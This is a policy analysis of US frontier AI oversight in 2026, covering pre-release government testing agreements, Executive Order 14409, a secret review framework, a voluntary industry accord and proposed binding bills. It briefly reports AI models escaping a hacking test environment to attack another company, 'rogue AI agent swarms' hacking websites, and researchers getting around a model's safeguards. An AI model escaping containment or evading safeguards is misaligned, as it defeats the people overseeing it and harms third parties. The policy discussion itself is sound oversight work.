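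Treating an incident as a trigger only if officials cited it may understate the delays, because officials tend to cite recent incidents. Measured from the Bhopal disaster in 1984, the chemical plant statute took almost 22 years instead of five. Counting from SolarWinds would add about five months to the delay for incident reporting. For pipelines, counting from the first known intrusions in 2011 would lengthen the delay from three weeks to about ten years.

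Some entries in the main table are judgments that another reader could reverse. EPA thought it might be able to regulate chemical plant security under the Clean Air Act, so the "doubtful" entry for chemical plants could reasonably be "yes". That would weaken the case for standing authority as a predictor, because an agency would have had the power and still left the problem to Congress for five years. The outcome of the British case was known before the conditions were applied to it, so it is not a blind test.

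## Frontier AI access programs in the United States

A frontier AI access program lets government testers or selected partners use an advanced AI model before or instead of its general release. The American programs rest on agreements between developers and a small federal office, on developers' choice of customers, and on Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026. No law requires developers to join. But ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a separate power to take two of Anthropic's models off the market, and critics have since argued that developers have little real choice.

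The programs let government officials test a model before release to learn what it could help an attacker do. They also give selected companies and agencies early access, so that these defenders can use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers have the same tool.

Early access matters to defenders because repairs take time. Suppose a model can find a flaw in software that 1,000 hospitals use. An attacker with the model has to find the flaw, while the software's maker has to find it, write a patch and get all the hospitals to install it. Releasing the model to everyone at once therefore favors the attacker. A few weeks' head start helps the defenders, but it also keeps a useful product from everyone else and gives the selected companies a lead over their rivals.

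### Testing agreements with CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.

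On May 5, 2026, CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes their purpose as evaluation before release and other research. Developers may also give the testers versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Safeguards make a model refuse dangerous requests, and testing the ordinary version might measure only how well it refuses. Attackers often get around refusals, so officials also need to know what the model can do without safeguards.

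The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in the original agreements: they did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and they left out some frontier developers. The May agreements added developers, but Meta was not among the five companies that CAISI had announced. No statute requires a developer to sign, so the agreements are voluntary, like the reviews that TSA offered pipeline companies before 2021, which Colonial Pipeline could keep postponing.

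### Restricted release to selected defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and gave a handful of partners access through a program called Project Glasswing. OpenAI has a similar group, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model. Until that summer the two companies decided for themselves which businesses and agencies could use their most powerful models, often including major business customers, according to a CNBC report reprinted in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

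That account describes who got access but not what an applicant would need to qualify. Choosing large customers makes some sense for security, because one repair at a big software or cloud company can protect thousands of others. It also makes commercial sense for the developer, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason decided a given case. Small organizations are at a disadvantage either way. A town water utility, for example, probably has nobody who could use such a model or fix the flaws it finds.

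CNBC reported in July, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had started to dictate which companies could use new frontier models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a shift of power from the companies to the government. The order President Trump had signed six weeks earlier gives the government a smaller role than that.

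### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump was due to sign a broader order on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked parts of it. This reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders, as Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, recounts. An earlier draft would reportedly have given the government up to 90 days with a model. The signed version, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains in full, allows up to 30. Section 3 works like this:

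1. **Benchmark.** The Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The process also sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. **Designation.** The director of the NSA decides whether a model meets the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. A developer can ask for a decision while it is still building the model.
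3. **Government access.** A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government has to protect the developer's secrets.
4. **Choice of partners.** The developer and the government work together to choose the trusted partners, the organizations that get early access. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

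The order required the agencies to have all this ready within 60 days, by August 1. It imposes no duties or penalties on developers.

The 30 days run before the release to partners, although some news reports have described them as running before the public release. For example, a developer that plans to give a covered model to trusted partners on October 31 could let the NSA start testing on October 1. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so the partners would then use the model for as long as the developer and the government agreed. Thirty days is a maximum, and a developer that offered a single day of testing would still comply with the order.

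The order does not specify what happens if the tests go badly. In the example, the NSA might find on October 20 that the model can break into a common kind of hospital equipment. Section 3 gives the agency no power to stop the release, so it would have to either find another law to use or persuade the developer to wait.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Because the threshold is classified, agencies can change it without public notice or consultation, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) pointed out. The NSA decides whether a model is covered, so companies can't exempt themselves as utilities did under the early grid standards. But a developer can largely avoid coverage by never asking the NSA for a decision.

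Section 3 ends by saying that nothing in it "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. Agencies therefore can't cite section 3 as their authority for requiring a license, but they can still use the powers they already have, which section 5 expressly leaves intact. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, reads the disclaimer as a ban on mandatory licensing, which is broader than its wording.

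### The unpublished framework

On August 4, 2026, companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms went to Washington to review a draft of the voluntary framework that the order required, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The White House had no plans to publish it, and only potential participants would know the details. The administration finalized the framework that month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

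Stan (2026) reported in September, in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, that open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview. Their absence is unfair, and it is also a practical problem. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can admit partners first, widen access gradually and shut the model off if something goes wrong. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. Open models may therefore need different rules from the staged release that suits OpenAI, and the people who know most about those rules had little part in the discussion.

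Some senators wrote to the administration for information about the framework, and a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked it to publish the text. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to enforce its own request for information, as Allen (2026) announced on September 2 in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). Adam Conner, who directs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, listed basic questions that remained open, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

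### Closed criteria and the case for secrecy

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling" and objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), also by Liu and published by the Federation of American Scientists in October, makes three more detailed objections. The order does not publicly define a covered frontier model. The NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The order also sets no criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can judge whether an organization deserves the status or was wrongly refused it.

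The security case for keeping the benchmark secret is reasonable. A published test would show hackers and foreign governments which kinds of attack the NSA worries about most, and might reveal software flaws known only to the agency. Developers could also train a model to score just below the threshold. The test results are sensitive too, and the Congressional Research Service warns that gathering details of many companies' models in federal systems creates a target for hackers.

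The argument for secrecy is much weaker for the rest of the framework. The order classifies only the benchmarking process. An attacker would learn very little from the criteria for trusted partners, the length of the partner stage or the way a developer can dispute a designation. The government has published criteria and kept sensitive details secret in other security programs. It published the list of chemicals and threshold amounts that brought a plant into the chemical security program, but kept individual plants' security plans confidential. Customs officials publish the criteria for the trusted importer program, but not the full workings of the system that scores cargo for risk. Keeping the list of partners secret could be reasonable, since hackers could use it to find where to steal a powerful model, but that isn't a reason to hide what a partner must do to qualify.

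Liu proposes two fixes. NIST would publish criteria for partners based on what an organization does, and the Defense Department would bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors of the evaluation standards. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be well placed to find technical errors in the benchmark but less independent if the NSA were under pressure to favor or punish a particular company. The first proposal seems better because it costs little and needs nobody's clearance.

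### The September 2026 accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page document at the White House. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using "super intelligence" as his preferred name for AI in general. It is also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft, which has a CAISI testing agreement, is not on the list.

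Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behavior during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
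3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that does its own check.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards. The accord mentions that it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law.

None of the accord's four layers requires a company to show a model to the government, so the accord supplements the access programs without extending them. It covers more kinds of risk than Executive Order 14409 and includes an outside check, which the chemical industry's Responsible Care program lacked in its first years. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, and officials announced no equivalent of the chemical association's power to expel members. Regular meetings between competitors also raise antitrust questions, and a president's approval is no defense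 to an antitrust claim.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that officials announced no way to enforce it. The phrase has almost no legal effect. A court will enforce a promise as a contract if the parties intended a legal obligation, the terms are clear enough to apply, and each side gave something in exchange. In the accord, the companies agreed on what they "should" do, and the government promised nothing specific in return. A company that skipped its outside audit would break its word, but the government could not fine it or sue it for breach of contract.

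The accord could still have legal effects indirectly:

- **Consumer protection.** The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives customers about its practices. Duball points out that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse.
- **Investors.** Anthropic had issued a prospectus for selling shares to the public. A company that tells investors it has these controls when it doesn't could face a securities fraud claim.
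- **Negligence.** Someone harmed by a model could cite the accord as evidence of what careful developers do, as plaintiffs can with the NIST framework.

All three depend on what a company does or claims afterward, and the signature alone is probably not enough.

Reactions to the Joint Commitment on Frontier AI depended largely on what people thought the alternative was. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as a path toward self-regulation that left other questions open. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting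 optimism and self-policing. Trump argued that outsiders have great difficulty examining such complex models, which fits poorly with his June order directing the NSA to examine them.

### Whether developers can really refuse

Conner made his case most fully in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the government now decides what standard a frontier model must meet, who can use it early and when the public gets it. No single step created a licensing system, in his view, but the steps add up to one. He relies mainly on three events:

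- **June 12.** The Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. These controls restrict the supply of certain technology to foreigners, and an online service has users everywhere, so the public lost access. The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they returned.
- **June 26.** OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a "small group of trusted partners" and explained that the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", because the company had planned to open the model to everyone.
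- **July 8.** Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch. It came the next day, 13 days after the limited one.

Conner concludes that the export controls are an implicit threat to every developer. He concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and he worries more about who decides to restrict a model than about whether the government should ever do so. He argues that a president could secretly choose one party's national committee as a trusted partner and not the other's, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. Conner wants Congress to give the executive branch a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review.

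The administration says companies make their own decisions about AI releases. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' AI releases, and the order disclaims licensing. Some outside analysts read the order similarly. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* saw little appetite for regulating the industry. Liu classed the order as soft law because a developer that departs from it cannot be legally punished.

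Critics on the right share some of Conner's concern. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout praised the order on the day Trump signed it for rejecting mandatory licensing, but warned that secret benchmarks and federal designations could still become gatekeeping that favors established companies. After the export controls, Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), saw a policy aimed first at taking down Anthropic. His suspicion is understandable, since the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with the company since February. But two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI, a rival, to limit its release, so hostility to Anthropic can't be the whole explanation.

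Comparing the current arrangement with an ordinary license helps to locate the disagreement:

| Feature of a license | Frontier AI models in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A duty to apply | None |
| A standard that applicants can read | Classified benchmark and unpublished framework |
| A decision before release | Reported for GPT-5.6, but the White House denies giving approvals |
| A penalty for going ahead without one | None in the order; export controls hit one developer |
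| A right to appeal | None in the order |

Conner's weakest claim is that the government punishes companies for not complying. The Commerce Department acted in June and the framework wasn't ready until August, so the export controls can't have been a penalty for staying out of it. Conner also doesn't identify a request that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI's decision is better evidence of pressure, because the company said publicly that it changed its plans at the government's request. It might have made the change without pressure, since it already limited access to its cybersecurity model, but Altman's complaint makes that unlikely.

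Heath (2026) makes the stronger objection in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, arguing that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Three states could challenge EPA's 2023 water memorandum because they could read it and point to the duties it created. A developer would struggle to challenge a request that leaves no public record and is made under a framework outsiders can't see. A company that depends on the government's goodwill also has good reasons not to try.

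Joining the framework is legally voluntary, but a developer's control over its release date is less secure. The government has shown that it can take a model off the market under existing law, and developers have to plan for that whether or not they join. The export controls were fully compulsory, although they applied to one company's models and came from a different source of authority. A good test would be a developer declining to join and then releasing a model as capable as Mythos. If nothing happened, the administration's account would look right. If the Commerce Department intervened, the important question would be whether it had evidence of danger or was acting only on the developer's refusal to join.

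### Money and staff

The order provides no money and depends on existing appropriations. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury Department had not specifically requested fiscal year 2027 funds for the clearinghouse the order told it to set up. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and the White House launched it in mid-July, about two weeks late. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. After CISA's staff cuts, it is uncertain how much help those organizations will get.

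The testing office is in a weaker position. Chris Fall had just become CAISI's director when it signed the May agreements. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes a tiny center that by November had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the center is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department.

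These changes affect what outsiders can learn from the tests, because the center's reports could have given them some idea of what government testers found, while the NSA's benchmark is classified from the start. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee voted in June to write the center into law and authorize funding for it. Until Congress passes such a law, a later administration could close the center, just as the Trump administration rescinded Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had assigned some similar tasks.

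### Record of dates

| | Government testing | Early access for selected partners |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary program began | August 2024 (agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI) | April 2026 (Project Glasswing) |
| Statute first covered it | None by June 2026, when a House committee approved a bill | None |
| First enforceable duty | None | None to take part; June 12, 2026 for Anthropic, through export controls on two models |
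| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary | Voluntary in law; the framework was still unpublished on October 13 |

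## How frontier AI access programs could become binding

No federal law requires an AI developer to show the government a model before releasing it. Members of Congress proposed several bills on frontier AI in 2026, but only some would require this. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced.

Frontier AI meets only some of the conditions from the earlier cases. It has had incidents, there are very few companies to regulate, and industry has shown some support. But no agency has clear power over releases, and in November President Trump told foreign leaders that he opposed robust regulation.

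### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, they broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that one of the models had not yet been released, and that OpenAI promised stronger protections around future tests.

In September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had hacked public websites (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The same month, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Leaders of several large AI companies then called for slower development.

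Lawmakers mostly used these events to support bills they already wanted. Hawley and Blumenthal cited the swarms to seek a vote on an existing bill. The FRONTIER Act, the main House bill, came out days after the July attack, but it grew out of a June draft and its text mentions no incident. One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, later sought to add language on containing models because of the attack (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The "kill switch" bill has the closest link to the attack, since its sponsors introduced it within days and *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presented it as a response.

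The 2003 blackout also helped people who already had a bill, but both it and the Colonial attack disrupted millions of lives. The July attack's only known victim was one technology company, so it put much less pressure on Congress.

The July attack is also a weak argument for mandatory early access, because the model escaped during the developer's own tests, before any deadline tied to its release would have applied. Rules on containment and internal testing would address that failure more directly.

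### What the federal proposals would require

| Proposal | Who must comply | Main duty | Consequence of refusing | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, in three tiers | Publish safety reports, undergo audits, report incidents | Up to $1 million a day | Sent to House committees on July 23 |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061) | Providers of frontier models | Give the NSA access 21 days before release | At least $100,000 a day | Introduced |
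| "Kill switch" bill | Companies that CISA would define | Be able to shut a model down, and obey shutdown orders | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | Introduced July 23 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Developers of advanced AI | Submit to an Energy Department evaluation before deployment | Steep penalties | Sponsors sought a vote in September |
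| Senate negotiators' draft | AI companies | Show that they take reasonable precautions | Commerce could block unsafe models | Talks stalled by September 29 |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier developers | Undergo outside evaluation | A court could block a model | Under revision in October |

Of these proposals, only Senator Mark Warner's S. 5061 and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill clearly require companies to give the government information or access before release. MeriTalk describes the Hawley–Blumenthal bill as a mandatory evaluation program. A third bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would require access 45 days before release, but an attempt to pass it failed on September 29, 2026.

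The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, but it would leave the access programs voluntary. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets duties in tiers:

1. **Every frontier developer** must publish a report on each new model by the time it is deployed, including any assessments of catastrophic risk. It must report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
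2. **Large developers** must also follow a published plan for managing risk, pay for a yearly independent audit and register with Commerce. These are companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.
3. **Very large developers** must also hire a licensed verification organization, which reports at least every six months on whether their safeguards are adequate. This tier starts above $5 billion in revenue and at $10 billion in spending.

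A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer that first gave a model confidentially to selected partners for security reasons could delay the public report if it sent the report to Commerce. Officials would then get the report but not access to the model.

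The act would also let the Commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Defying an order could bring penalties of $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring ten years in prison. No official, "including the President", could restrict a model on that ground in any other way. The secretary would have to publish final orders and a court could review them, which would partly address Conner's complaint about unwritten licensing. But the government could still use export controls on other grounds.

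Talks led by Senators Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar briefly looked more promising than the House bill. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill within a week. The negotiators were considering a "duty of care" that would let the Commerce secretary ask a company to prove it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprinted Reuters story. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

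The talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Thune was still working on a bill in October. Other senators had proposed narrower disclosure rules, which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026).

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of Thune's negotiations. On October 7 she published principles that would have NIST set standards and require continuous testing by the government and outside groups, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Earlier in 2026 she had cosponsored a bill to write NIST's AI center into law with only voluntary testing standards. That bill had not passed when she called for required testing, so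 growing alarm about AI explains her shift better than any effect of writing the center into law.

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on October 16. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, from The Next Web (October 2026), reports that evaluators under the draft would not need licenses and that the government would have to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk before it could block a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary act first and defend the order later. Safety advocates called Anthropic's version weaker, and the company agreed to rewrite the draft's language on state laws.

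### Coverage, money and expiry

The FRONTIER Act itself defines who must comply, which avoids the main cause of delay in the 2022 incident reporting law. Large developers would have to publish their plans and hire auditors within a year of enactment, even if Commerce had not finished its regulations.

The third tier could take much longer. Its duty begins a year after Commerce licenses the first verification organization that can take a client, so it would never begin if Commerce never licensed one. The defense certification program ran short of assessors for its tens of thousands of suppliers. A handful of AI developers would need far fewer assessors, but it may be harder to find people who understand frontier models and are independent of the companies that build them.

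The kill switch bill leaves the definition of covered companies to CISA, which still hasn't finished its incident reporting rule. The June text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) similarly leaves regulators to set the thresholds and designate the developers. Either bill could therefore pass quickly but not bind any company for years.

The FRONTIER Act appropriates no money, and its registration fees would cover only the cost of registration. Commerce would have to build a new office while its existing AI testing center has almost no staff. The NSA, which would receive models under Warner's bill, is much better equipped. The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, so opponents could not end it the way they ended the chemical program, by blocking a renewal.

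### One release under two sets of rules

Suppose a developer plans to give a model with strong hacking abilities to trusted partners on February 15, 2027, and to the public on March 1. The table compares today's rules with Warner's bill and shows how a 45-day period would change the deadline.

| | Today's voluntary framework | Mandatory access |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the rules apply | The NSA designates the model, but the developer can choose not to take part | The law's definition of a frontier model |
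| When the government gets access | From January 16 at the earliest, if the developer agrees | By February 8 under the 21-day bill; by January 15 under a 45-day rule |
| What the developer hands over | Access on agreed terms | The model's weights and details of how it runs |
| What refusal costs | No penalty in the order | At least $100,000 a day while the model is available |

PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) gives the handover terms and the fine. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that the 21 days are counted back from the date the model is introduced into interstate or foreign commerce. Giving the model to partners in several states might already count as commerce, in which case the developer would have to hand it over by January 25, or by January 1 under a 45-day rule.

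If the developer released the model without giving the NSA access and kept it available for 30 days, the minimum fine would be $3 million. The minimum for a full year would be $36.5 million, which is less than 1 percent of revenue for a company earning $5 billion a year. The minimum alone would therefore not deter the largest developers, although a court could impose more.

Today's framework does not let officials stop a dangerous release, and making access mandatory would not by itself change that. They would need a separate power, such as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders. A useful binding program would probably combine mandatory access with that power. It would also need strict security for the model weights, since anyone who stole them from the government would have the whole model.

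### Routes that need no new federal law

An agency can act quickly under its existing powers. In June, Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic after the government learned of a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards. It lifted the controls later that month.

That power is a poor basis for a testing program. It can block access, but it was not designed to make a company hand over a model or to set a standard for safe release. President Biden's 2023 order came closer by using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A later president could try the same approach, but Congress has to renew the act periodically, and a developer could argue in court that the act doesn't authorize such a requirement.

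The government could require early access for testing before an agency buys an AI model. It already sets conditions on the AI it buys. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to make sure their AI was truthful and free of certain "ideological dogmas", as MeriTalk reported. An early access requirement would bind developers that want federal contracts, but the large ones have many other customers, and the government also wants the best models for itself. The Defense Department's retreat on outside assessments shows that a buyer can give way quickly when it fears losing suppliers.

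Frontier developers already have binding duties under state law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares laws in California, New York and Illinois that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Neither law requires developers to give officials access to a model before release.

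California passed its law in 2025, before the incidents of 2026. Several developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mainly required them to keep publishing them and to be accurate. The first grid standards became enforceable in a similar way, after the industry had written many of them. Making early access binding would be harder, because most of it depends on private agreements and an unpublished framework.

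### The fight over state laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order couldn't cancel those laws by itself, so supporters of a single national standard still need an act of Congress or favorable court rulings.

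The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release. The July bill would override state laws only on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, but that override would have no end date. State attorneys general could enforce many of the federal duties.

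The sponsors say a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called overriding state law a "generational mistake". His objection is strongest if the federal rules turn out weak or late, because states could no longer fill the gap, and weaker if the federal law works, because few developers need to write multiple versions of the same incident report.

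Congress passed the 2006 chemical law partly by not addressing whether it would override state law. That may be harder with AI, because a single national standard is one of the main things companies would gain from a federal law. Leaving out an override could win over some opponents but lose the industry support that helped the earlier laws pass.

### The case for binding law now, and the case against

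In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, ARI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and other groups argued that voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies allow, and asked for government-set standards with mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). The record of other industries supports their argument. Power companies decided that they owned nothing critical, Colonial postponed its review, and defense contractors gave themselves inaccurate security scores. Waiting for a disaster before making rules binding also makes less sense if the first one could be very large.

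One objection is that Congress would write bad rules in a hurry. TSA's second pipeline directive, for example, had problems that engineers had to point out after it took effect. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, thinks the FRONTIER Act reduces this risk because it licenses verifiers to judge each company's safeguards instead of fixing technical standards in the statute. That makes the rules easier to update but also makes them depend heavily on the verifiers' judgment and independence.

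Large companies could also shape the rules to suit themselves. OpenAI now supports the bill's independent audits, the first time it has backed a federal mandate of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Established companies can afford audits more easily than new rivals. The bill's tiers reduce that advantage, since small developers would mostly have to publish reports and disclose incidents. The current arrangement also favors large companies, because small open-source developers were mostly absent when officials previewed the framework.

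The AI industry is divided over binding rules. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* covers objections from NetChoice, a technology trade group, about audits and trade secrets. The bill partly addresses these objections by letting developers impose security rules on auditors and redact published reports. The division matters because none of the laws in the earlier cases passed over united opposition from the main trade groups.

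President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson worry that strict rules would hold back American companies, and Trump has pointed to China's promise not to restrict AI. How much a delay would matter depends on the size of the American lead. Forty-five days is half of a three-month lead and a small share of a two-year one. But the rule would delay only the release, so the developer could keep training and using its models in the meantime. The developer would mostly lose sales and get customer feedback later. A rule that also restricted development inside the company would set it back more.

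The companies' own promises could weaken the case for a law. In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, firms that can coordinate find it easier to offer just enough voluntary action to prevent regulation, and six signatories is a very small group. The White House accord came on September 29, after reports that the Senate talks had stalled, so it can't have caused the stall, but it might make the talks harder to restart.

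### Where the precedents fit badly

Power companies and pipeline operators were often the victims of the failures that led to new rules, but in July 2026 an AI developer's own test harmed another company. The chemical industry, whose neighbors bore much of the danger, is therefore a closer precedent for AI. Outsiders can't fix a developer's safeguards themselves, which strengthens the case for a binding duty on developers.

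AI also advances much faster than agencies write rules. CISA has been working on its incident reporting rule for more than four years, and several generations of models have come out in that time. The FRONTIER Act gives Commerce 180 days to write its main regulations under the ordinary process, and few agencies finish that quickly. The act's computing threshold could also become outdated. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computing power, so a dangerous model might eventually need fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. The act lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

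The small number of frontier developers makes binding rules easier to apply. TSA reached about 100 pipeline operators in three weeks, and an agency with clear authority could notify the leading AI companies in a day. But a small group can also lobby together more easily against a law. Each of these companies has far more money and influence than a typical pipeline operator, and the government depends on them for its own AI.

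Open-weight models are the hardest to fit into any of these bills, because a shutdown order can't recall weights that a developer has already published. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would cover modified versions and anyone who knowingly helped the developer evade the orders, but someone abroad with no connection to the developer could keep using a copy. Testing before release is therefore a government's last chance to prevent harm from these models rather than respond to it. That makes mandatory access more useful for open models than for closed ones, but an American law would have little power over foreign developers that publish their weights.
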